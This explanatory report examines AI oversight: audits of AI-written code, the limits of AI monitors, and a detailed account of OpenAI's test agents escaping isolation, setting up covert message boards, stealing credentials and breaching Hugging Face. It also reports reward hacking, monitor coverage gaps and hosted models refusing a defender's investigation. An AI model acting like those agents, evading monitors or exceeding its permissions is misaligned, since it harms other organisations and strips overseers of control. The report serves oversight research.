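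The typical regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as in early 2024. Someone other than the contributor reviewed close to 80 per cent of changes with no detected AI, about the same share as before. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappears when projects are weighted by their number of contributors. Among 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, usually with automation, the share of changes reviewed by a human fell from about half in early 2024 to a fifth in June 2026, although the fall was smaller among projects active throughout the period.

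Reviewers also left fewer comments per line of code. In early 2024 they left 3.96 comments per thousand lines reviewed. By June 2026 they left 1.82 per thousand on changes with no detected AI and 1.44 on AI-written changes. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that reviewers are paying less attention.

Their totals also show that longer changes account for much of the fall. The average reviewed change with no detected AI grew from about 370 lines to 600, while the number of comments on it fell by about a quarter, from 1.45 to 1.10, so comments per line fell by more than half. AI-written changes were longer still, at about 770 lines, but received almost the same number of comments. Reviewers seem to leave slightly fewer comments on each change than before, regardless of its length.

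Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may study a change closely and find nothing to say, or leave small corrections to an AI reviewer. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which few people would read. The group with no detected AI surely contains some AI-written code, which makes the comparison between the groups less clear. Open-source projects may also differ from private ones, because their contributors have different incentives and often work for different employers.

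### How a comprehension audit would work

Bodkin and colleagues propose a "comprehension audit" to test whether people at an AI developer understand the work they approve. Auditors would question staff about a "contribution", meaning a piece of research or engineering with a purpose and someone accountable for it, such as a new training method. A contribution may consist of hundreds of pull requests. If nobody could explain the contribution, the developer would have to halt releases that depend on it. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results would be accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did.

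The process would run as follows.

1. Outside auditors with expert knowledge spend time learning the developer's systems and methods. Developers could also use internal auditors.
2. The auditors follow the developer's work and look for warning signs, such as a team that merges much more code with fewer comments per line.
3. They select contributions within a fixed budget. They choose some for importance or warning signs and others at random, so that they can track trends.
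4. They study the code, experiments and records without telling the team. They may use AI to prepare but must understand the material themselves.
5. They call a meeting at short notice, for perhaps 90 minutes. It resembles the oral examination of a thesis.
6. They grade the team's understanding and write a report, which the team can appeal.

At the meeting, the team may use AI to find and display its work but not to answer questions. For each important topic, at least one person must be able to answer. The auditors look for understanding that existed when the team approved the work, and they follow up on answers that sound rehearsed. They expect different depths of understanding for different topics:

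| Depth | Topics |
|---|---|
| Thorough understanding | Design, how the code behaves, how and why the team made its decisions |
| Good familiarity | Main findings and the analysis of results |
| No more than is usual in the field | The model's inner workings and the root causes of its behaviour |

As the last row shows, engineers can be expected to know what their own training program does, even though nobody fully understands a modern AI model.

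A team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes gaps in less important areas, or fail. It fails if it has even one critical gap. The developer must then pause any release that depends on the contribution, including internal use, until the auditors confirm that the team has closed the gap. A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the developer would have to withdraw affected releases. The pause continues during an appeal. If the team does not meet the auditors in time, the same restrictions apply until it does. Individuals would not face discipline, since fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they don't know.

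In one of the proposal's fictional examples, a team's program runs many experiments and automatically passes along the best-scoring model. The team leader explains the design well and says the program excludes interrupted runs from the ranking. When an auditor asks to see the code that does this, the team finds that the program instead fills in an interrupted run's missing scores with the median of the others, so an unfinished run could rank first on scores it never produced. The team fails the audit, even though colleagues had reviewed every pull request and the automated tests had passed.

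### Cost and weak points

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of 22 audits, enough for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of contributions would fail. They estimate that the pilot would take two auditors three months, or about 1,000 hours, plus 150 hours from the developer's staff. Each audit would therefore take about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours. If only 5 per cent of contributions would fail, 90 audits would almost certainly find at least one failure, but they would occupy about eight full-time auditors for three months. A rich developer could easily afford this, but finding eight independent people who know enough about frontier AI would be harder, particularly if several developers wanted them at once.

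Beyond those hours, researchers would need even more time to understand their work before approving it, so that they could be sure of passing. This would use up some of the time that AI saves, though the rule is partly intended to make researchers understand what they approve. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. But if AI output keeps growing much faster than people can learn about it, the rule would limit development, and developers under competitive pressure would have a strong reason to weaken it.

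Understanding also does not guarantee good work. In a second fictional example, an engineer gets an odd test result, runs the test again and reports only the second result. The engineer admits they cannot justify this but still passes the audit, because it tests knowledge and not scientific judgement. Teams could also learn an AI-written explanation of their code. Short notice and follow-up questions make this harder, but a convincing explanation might get a team through 90 minutes of questions even if it were wrong about the code.

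No developer has tried the method, and the pilot might not show whether it works. If every team passed, the staff might understand their work well or the questions might be too easy, and Bodkin and colleagues accept that the results would not show which. Auditors could address this by including a few teams that had deliberately accepted an agent's work without reading it. If those teams also passed, the test would be too weak.

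An organisation could run these audits itself, but an internal auditor who fails a team may delay their own employer's launch. Outside auditors are freer to fail a team, unless they depend on the developer for fees or continued access. Bodkin and colleagues therefore see mandatory audits, in which the developer cannot choose its auditor, as a strong safeguard. Even these audits would come too late to stop an agent that does harm while it works.

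### AI output that nobody asked for

Comprehension audits can question only the people who directed the work, but many organisations must also review AI output that strangers send them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. About 4 per cent of the total were therefore marked as fixed, though some reports may have been recent and some fixes may not have reached the ledger. Even when a report is correct, a maintainer has to confirm the flaw, write a repair and release it. Patent offices may face a similar problem. Naito reports that Japan's received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous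 month's number, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito would cap how much such institutions accept for review. A cap suits patents better than security flaws, since a flaw remains dangerous while its report waits. A developer that finds thousands of flaws could instead send a tested repair with each report, or lend the maintainers staff to check the reports.

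## Using AI systems to monitor AI systems

A company that cannot read everything its agents do can leave most of the reading to AI monitors. If this works, the company may be able to keep up with its agents without outside help.

AI agents are in some ways easier to monitor than people. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that agents leave detailed logs, often including their reasoning, and that a company can watch them continuously, which would be impractical or unacceptable with human employees. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which concerns decisions by government agencies, adds that an AI overseer could in theory examine every decision instead of a sample. The alternative to AI review is often no review, even though people may prefer a human reviewer.

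Some monitors check an action before it runs and can block it. Others work offline, which GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes as reviewing actions after the agent has taken them. Human reviewers then judge whatever the monitor flags and decide how to respond. Monitors also differ in what they read. Some read only actions, while *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) defines a chain-of-thought monitor as one that also reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers.

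### How OpenAI watches its own coding agents

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described an offline monitoring system that used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, to read everything an agent saw and did, along with the agent's reasoning. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, the system covered about 99.9 per cent of OpenAI's internal coding traffic. People reviewed the more serious cases within about 30 minutes.

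The monitor flagged agents that tried to work around restrictions or upload files to the public internet. OpenAI attributed most of this to eagerness to finish the task, and said it had found no real cases of sabotage or of agents secretly pursuing their own goals. In one case, a program had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, and the agent began to reply with demands that the "user" run destructive commands. OpenAI interpreted this as extreme confusion, while some outside readers thought the agent wanted the requests to stop. A monitor can find such an exchange among millions, but someone still has to interpret it.

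OpenAI also said that the monitor had flagged everything its employees reported independently, and more. This shows that the monitor noticed more than busy staff did, but not how often it missed things, because nobody knows what both overlooked.

The stated gap was the remaining 0.1 per cent of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups. METR, an outside evaluator, later found larger gaps elsewhere, according to *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026). It estimated that 99.2 per cent of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was eligible for monitoring, compared with roughly 75 to 94 per cent of other agent traffic that reached OpenAI's stronger models through its programming interface. If harmful actions were spread evenly across this other agent traffic, a monitor that caught 90 per cent of the harmful actions it read would catch only 68 to 85 per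 cent of the total.

Monitoring also helps only where it is switched on. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have detected the July activity that reached Hugging Face, but it had disabled some safeguards to test what the models could do.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a monitoring system with several layers that the company had in place by October. Probes first check a model's internal computations for telling patterns. A reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation follow, and then people respond. The system has so many layers because a single one can produce many alerts.

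### The arithmetic of alerts

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the rest. The company then gets about 1,009 alerts a day, of which 1,000 are false. At five minutes each, the alerts take 84 hours to review, which would occupy fourteen reviewers for six hours each.

Reading all one million actions at the same pace would take more than 83,000 hours, so the monitor cuts the work by 99.9 per cent. But a reviewer would see about 111 false alarms for each real one, and a similar run of harmless requests seems to have worn down the users of Claude Code.

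If *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *r* the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alerts that are real = *rb* ÷ (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When harm is very rare, even a good monitor's alerts are mostly false alarms. For half of the alerts in this example to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about nine harmless actions in a million.

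A second monitor can re-examine whatever the first one flags. Anthropic built its automated check for Claude Code this way. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged actions. When Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two stages together wrongly flagged 0.4 per cent. But in 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share that the check missed from 6.6 per cent to 17 per cent.

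The second stage therefore removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms and 11 per cent of the correct ones. The same proportions would change the example as follows.

| Per day | One monitor | With a second filter |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 1,000 | 47 |
| Harmful actions flagged | 9 | 8 |
| Harmful actions missed | 1 | 2 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 15% |
| Human time | 84 hours | 4.6 hours |

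One person could now handle the alerts, but one more harmful action a day would get through. That is acceptable if the typical harm is a deleted test file, but not if it is a leaked customer database. The estimate rests on only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. If the number of actions rose 4.6-fold a year, in line with the world's capacity to run agents, the human time needed would return to 84 hours in just under two years.

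Anthropic further reduces the human time needed by sending most blocked actions back to the agent, which looks for a safer alternative. Claude Code prompts the user to take over approvals only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so a false alarm usually only makes the agent retry once. An offline monitor cannot do this because it reviews actions after they have happened.

### Checks that fail together

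In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, adding human review to an automated check would have made almost no difference. The check missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those. Together they would have caught 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. The testers did worse on the commands that the check missed than on the ones it caught, which suggests that some commands were hard for both. People may look more carefully at a command they know has been flagged, but that doesn't help with the commands that the check misses.

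Two AI monitors can share weaknesses too, especially if they come from the same developer. Critics of OpenAI's system asked whether a model could be trusted to report on another copy of itself. OpenAI replied that it also runs other monitors on each session, including older models. This helps to the extent that the older models make different mistakes, but they may be less able to follow what a newer agent is doing.

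### What there is to observe

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, examines how long current oversight methods will keep working. The team interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature and added its own analysis. UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, names four things an overseer can observe. For each one, the table gives a reason it is useful now and a pressure that could weaken it.

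| What overseers observe | Why it helps now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activations (a model's internal computations) | People can interpret some of them | Further training may change how a model represents ideas |
| Chain of thought | Models do much of their complex reasoning in readable text | New designs may reason without text |
| External actions | Some harmful actions are obvious | Tasks become harder for people to understand |
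| Communication between agents | Agents communicate in text | Future systems may keep information in less readable forms |

The report found that existing methods largely work well for today's systems. Taylor, giving a personal view, writes that developers can usually catch an AI that deliberately does something bad, for example from its reasoning or its own admission. Flaws that the model is unaware of are usually much harder to find.

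Written reasoning is the most informative of the four at present. *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, tested how well monitors detect "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. A monitor that read the agent's reasoning did much better than one that saw only its actions and outputs. Anthropic's check for Claude Code, by contrast, sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but none of the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and tool results made the check worse at catching cases where Claude had overstepped.

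These findings are compatible because the two monitors check for different things. One checks whether a user authorised a deletion, which depends mainly on what the user wrote, while the other checks whether an agent is cheating on a task, which may depend on an intention that the finished code may not show. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

### Why the view may get worse

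*Loss of Oversight* identifies more than twenty ways in which oversight could weaken. Some are already visible. For example, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use. Others depend on design choices developers have yet to make. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains that standard models cannot do long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Models designed to reason internally, which is known as latent reasoning, would not need to write their reasoning down, and methods for reading a model's internal computations are not yet good enough to replace the text.

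Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative while leaving it readable. In a small training run that put pressure on this reasoning, Google found that the share of reward hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent, according to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training, so that those signals remain an independent check. They also recommend using several methods that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, and measuring whether each still works. Many developers do not routinely track the properties that oversight relies on, so some of that oversight could weaken without anyone noticing.

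The case for decline rests on expert judgement about systems that mostly do not exist yet. Some of the twenty possible causes may not occur, and the report's ratings cover only the period before AI research is fully automated. Its finding that current methods work is also limited to models as they stood in the spring of 2026.

The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning. They also disagreed about how well a developer could prevent serious harm by monitoring only a model's actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones. If this works well enough, losing the written reasoning would matter less. Otherwise, developers need stronger evidence before deployment that the model itself can be trusted.

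Much of that evidence comes from "honeypots", controlled scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Some experts doubted that the results mean much, partly because a model may treat an artificial scenario differently from real work. Experts also disagreed about training models to be honest and explain themselves. Such training could give overseers a new source of information, but a model might learn to be open only in situations that resemble its training. Developers can investigate both concerns with experiments, whereas the future of latent reasoning depends partly on whether it proves commercially useful.

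### Which limits monitors ease

AI monitors help most with volume, because they can read nearly everything and leave people a small, sometimes very small, share to review. Help Net Security reports that people at Anthropic review roughly thirty summaries a week from the monitoring of its internal agents. Because so few cases reach a person, the monitors make almost all of the judgements, and their accuracy matters more than the reviewers' diligence.

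AI monitors can help with the problem of speed if they check an agent's actions before it carries them out. In one session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training work on hundreds of chips. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. An offline review that took 30 minutes would have come too late, since an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) used methods from aviation and other dangerous industries to study a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents. The paper lists the delay in offline review among the developer's weak points. It also found that the public record does not identify who has the authority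 to pause or restrict a model. Each company may well have assigned that authority internally, but a fast alert is of little use if it goes to someone who cannot act on it.

Using AI systems as monitors only partly eases the difficulty of oversight. In OpenAI's paper on reasoning, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, effectively monitored a frontier reasoning model, so a monitor need not match an agent in every skill. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one, and detection depended on the relative strength of the agent and the monitor. A monitor that worked well on one agent can therefore fail on a stronger successor. Some judgements are also hard for reasons that have little to do with technical skill. In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, its check identified the danger but wrongly classed it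 as something the user had agreed to.

Monitors do nothing for reach. However many a retailer runs, none of them can read the instructions that a supplier gives its agent.

### Who checks the monitors?

A monitor's owner can learn from its alerts how often it raises a false alarm, but not what it missed. Random checks would rarely find the misses. In the example with one monitor, it misses one harmful action a day among nearly a million that it passes as harmless, so a daily sample of 1,000 would include that action about one day in a thousand. As with human reviewers, planting known errors is a better test. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of its current traffic.

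Outsiders can find weaknesses that a developer's own tests miss. Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, run simulated attacks against its check for two weeks. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 per cent to 7 per cent. Anthropic had never seen some of these attacks, so the improvement did not come only from fitting the check to known ones. The attacks were deliberately hard, so the 7 per cent figure is not an estimate of what the check misses in ordinary use.

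*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a similar test of OpenAI's system over three weeks in July and August. One evaluator from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's code and interviewed about a dozen of its staff. The evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. Cross reports that one of these could have left hundreds of agent actions unmonitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

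## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: two companies, each with half the evidence

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI's monitors covered nearly all of its coding agents' work, but not the tests in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. For about a week in July, Hugging Face knew that it had been attacked but not by whom, while OpenAI had records of the attack but had not recognised it as one.

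The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must find and exploit weaknesses in software. Two models took part in the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol is now a public product. The other, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage. OpenAI ran both with reduced safeguards to measure the most they could do. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access.

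### Six weeks of warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's August technical report traces the trouble to the training of its research models in May. On 12 May, an agent could not finish a task because a file was missing, so it left a note in a shared software store asking other agents for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also found a way onto the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

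On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents had gained administrator rights over the store the day before, but OpenAI found evidence of this only on 5 July, after their activity had put the store out of service.

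Staff then took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the flaw they had used. Rebuilding the store also wiped the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had fixed the problem. It resumed the tests on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents were back on the internet and had set up a new message board by a different method.

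The June responders knew about the message board, but OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about it or realise how much the agents were communicating. They therefore repaired a piece of software without asking why agents that should have been working alone were cooperating. OpenAI's technical report says that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted the same day, says they "should have". "Should have" is more accurate, because the June alert had already identified the behaviour that returned in July.

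The volume of data may have contributed. Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) cites four people familiar with the company's practices, who said that it often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were. But volume does not explain the decision of 27 June, because by then people had looked at the activity and understood a good part of it.

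### A weekend inside Hugging Face

On 9 July, the agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the internet, and used it as a base. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and posted them on the message board. About 19 hours later, early on Saturday 11 July, agents extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face's servers. They were running their own commands on those servers by the afternoon. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access in several groups of servers.

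The agents eventually ran code on 41 servers and copied four private collections of code. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* says the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. Their last recorded action was on the afternoon of Monday 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team cut off network access.

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 actions from the whole campaign. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day, with 7,677 on 11 July alone. That is more than five a minute, so a person reading them as they happened would have had about eleven seconds for each. Most of the actions failed. Failed attempts take a human attacker time and patience, but an agent can try again almost immediately.

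The damage could have been much worse. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to contain material from ExploitGym and a related test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that whenever the agent issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it requested only a simulation. Hugging Face had no control over whether the agent did this and could not have counted on it.

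### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face had also missed early signals. Each of the agents' first probes looked too minor to escalate, according to an article from the security training organisation SANS, whose author helped write a post-mortem of the incident. In *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, Evron reports from a briefing by the team that its systems raised alerts but ranked them at the wrong level. noze adds that nobody had connected the alerts while the attack was building.

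According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts the company's security alerts eventually connected them. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, even when an attacker works through a weekend.

The team then had to find out what the intruder had done. At five minutes per action, reviewing all 17,600 actions by hand would have taken 1,467 hours, or almost five working weeks for ten people reviewing six hours a day. Hugging Face instead had AI agents read the log, rebuild the sequence of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from false trails. The company says this took hours, while such work usually takes days. Evron reports that the response would have taken weeks without coding agents.

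Luck and skill also helped the responders. According to the company's summary, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, they recovered some of the agents' logs from the outside system that the agents had used as a base, and matched them to records from Hugging Face's servers. The agents had encrypted much of what they took, so a plain search found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that the team could identify after working out the encryption.

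Even so, Hugging Face couldn't tell from the logs who had sent the intruder. When it announced the intrusion on 16 July, it said that the intruder was an autonomous AI system but that it didn't know which model was involved. The system appeared to use software built for security research, and Evron says that text from a benchmark appeared throughout the traces. These clues suggested a test, but many companies and researchers run such tests.

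SANS says that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because responders could not tell scattered benchmark code from real tools for hiding an intruder. If the responders had known which test the agents were taking, they could have compared the suspicious files with the test's published material, though they might still have rebuilt the servers as a precaution.

The logs also gave an incomplete picture of the agents' motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI, which could read the agents' reasoning, found that most of them already had the answers they needed. They reasoned that the grader might also check whether they had found the answers in the right way, so many kept attacking Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the continued attacks did not improve their scores.

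### When hosted models refused to help

Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models hosted by other companies. This meant sending the models large amounts of real attack material, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone preparing one. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

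Hugging Face switched to running GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test such a model before they need it, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Those safeguards also make attacks harder for people who lack the skill to run a model themselves.

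The overseer's own tools limited its reach. Hugging Face depended on a safety decision that another company had made for everyone, and could not change it during an emergency. One organisation can address this alone by keeping a model in reserve, though Hugging Face was unusually well placed to do so because open models are its business. A hospital or a small software firm might lack both the machines and the staff.

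Developers could also vet defenders in advance and give them access with fewer restrictions. OpenAI already had such a scheme and says it added Hugging Face after the incident (OpenAI, 2026). SANS is sceptical of relying on exceptions and would prefer defenders to keep a model they have already tested. Defenders could do both, since vetted access could give them a stronger model, and a local one would still work if approval came late.

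### How the two investigations met

On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer and possible victim to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, but the later technical report gives 17 July.

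Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's own systems. At about noon Universal Time on 19 July, a security tool warned OpenAI of unusual activity involving credentials for the software store. Responders did not begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until more than five and a half hours later. In that time, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and could read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

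Nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored in an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an intrusion into its own systems. In its investigation, Hugging Face had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI publicly took responsibility the next day.

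The table shows what each company's records held before they compared them, whether or not anyone had yet recognised its importance.

| Evidence or power | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The agents' reasoning and messages | Yes | Fragments |
| Which test the agents were taking | Yes | Hints |
| Activity on Hugging Face's servers | Partly, through what agents sent back | Yes |
| Which stolen credentials no longer worked | No | Yes |
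| The outside account used for storage | Yes | Yes |
| The name of the OpenAI server | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to stop the agents | Yes | Only on its own systems |

The overlapping items made the match possible, but none of them proved much alone. Hugging Face could have read the name of an OpenAI server as a sign that the intruder had also attacked OpenAI, which was true. OpenAI could have assumed the credentials were leaked ones that its agents had collected but never used. Only Hugging Face could say that an intruder had stolen those credentials from its systems.

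Other organisations held smaller parts of the evidence. OpenAI found that the agents had entered four accounts on four public services during the Hugging Face attack, using one as a relay and another to store data. Forlini also notes that Hugging Face's detailed timeline did not name the product whose flaw had let the agents onto the internet, and that OpenAI named it a day later. Although the companies were cooperating openly by then, readers still had to combine information from both.

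### What earlier sharing could have changed

If the companies had compared records on 17 July, they might have found the link three days sooner. This could have given OpenAI two days to shut down the tests before the agents got into its research infrastructure, though it would not have protected Hugging Face, which had already stopped the intrusion. Hugging Face's public notice did not list the accounts and server names the company had found. Security teams often exchange such lists privately, and a search of OpenAI's records for the outside account could have revealed the link.

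A warning from OpenAI on 10 July might have helped more, because Hugging Face would have had about 19 hours to cancel the 14 exposed credentials. But OpenAI would first have had to notice what its agents were doing, and then it could have stopped them itself.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to warn Hugging Face about exposed credentials. On 26 May, agents doing unrelated work found six of them and used some to publish material on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion. Still, if OpenAI staff had examined it and told Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have cancelled those credentials and perhaps looked for others. Stopping the agents alone would have left the credentials available to anyone else who found them.

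The agents' speed made this harder. They went from exposed credentials to secrets inside Hugging Face in less than a day, while the two companies took a week after the attack ended to realise they were investigating the same incident. Even with a well-run system for exchanging warnings, companies would struggle to keep up if each message had to wait for working hours or a lawyer's approval.

Hugging Face could not resolve the incident alone because its reach was limited to its own systems. It could shut the agents out of those systems, but the agents kept running at OpenAI for another six days. More staff would not have given Hugging Face access to the agents' reasoning or the power to end the test.

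### What OpenAI could have done alone

Much of the evidence supports the objection that poor management causes such failures. OpenAI did not need another company's help to stop the run on 27 June, or to keep the tests closed in July until someone understood why the agents were communicating. Its signals stayed with separate teams, and an agreement with Hugging Face would not have led those teams to share them with each other. Hugging Face had also made avoidable mistakes. According to noze, a shared account had far wider permissions than it needed, which gave the agents access to several groups of servers at once.

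The test conditions were also unusual. The main model was an internal prototype that few staff used, and OpenAI had let some agents work on a problem for far longer than its products allow. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with a nearly impossible task and plenty of time were more likely to end up on the board.

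OpenAI says its ordinary safeguards would have made a large difference. After the incident, it built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its assignment. In some tests, this tendency fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's products. OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer, which checks certain actions before an agent carries them out, on records from the incident. In these preliminary experiments, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested.

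These results are good reason not to treat the incident as typical of what ordinary customers face. They are weaker evidence that the safeguards would have prevented it, partly because OpenAI ran the tests itself after it knew what had gone wrong. Even a hundredfold reduction can leave some attempts when a company runs very many agents, and the message board quickly made one agent's discovery available to the rest. A flag that only alerted staff might also have changed little, since the alert of 27 June did not stop the run.

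OpenAI had a reason to turn off safeguards that refuse dangerous requests, because they would have stopped it from measuring the models' full abilities in a test of dangerous skills. That reason does not apply to monitors that read an agent's reasoning and alert staff, because they can run without interfering with the test. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many training runs, but not on these evaluations. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

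Most of what is known about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack independently, but they focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's response. OpenAI's account is fairly damaging to the company, which makes it more credible, but it does not explain what the on-call staff knew on 27 June or why they judged that the run could continue.

Better management at OpenAI would probably have prevented this intrusion, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. Until 20 July, it didn't know it had any reason to ask about them.

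### OpenAI's changes

OpenAI's plan mainly addresses the failures inside the company. OpenAI is adding separate layers of isolation, so that a single flaw should no longer let an agent out, and removing direct and indirect internet access from high-risk tests. It now requires monitors to read the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all trial-and-error training and all evaluations where they can use tools. For its more capable Astra models, the rule also covers other work with tools.

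The new rules for responding to alerts may matter more. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If responders cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the responders confirmed that the activity was real but let it continue. Under the new rule, they would have had to pause the run if the alert had counted as severe.

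At the pace of 11 July, the agents would have taken about 320 actions in that hour. But they needed many hours to turn their first foothold at Hugging Face into wide control, so a pause after one hour could have prevented most of the damage. In a faster attack, the same pause might come too late. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and eventually wants severe alerts to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

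If most severe alerts prove false, staff will pause a lot of harmless research and may start looking for reasons to call alerts false. OpenAI has already accepted some delay. In late August, its largest planned run of this kind of training was still on hold, and Axios quoted a member of its technical staff as saying the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

OpenAI also plans to specify which teams must join a response, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This addresses the gap between the team that saw the agents in May and the leaders who reopened the tests in July. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents they are not authorised to work with.

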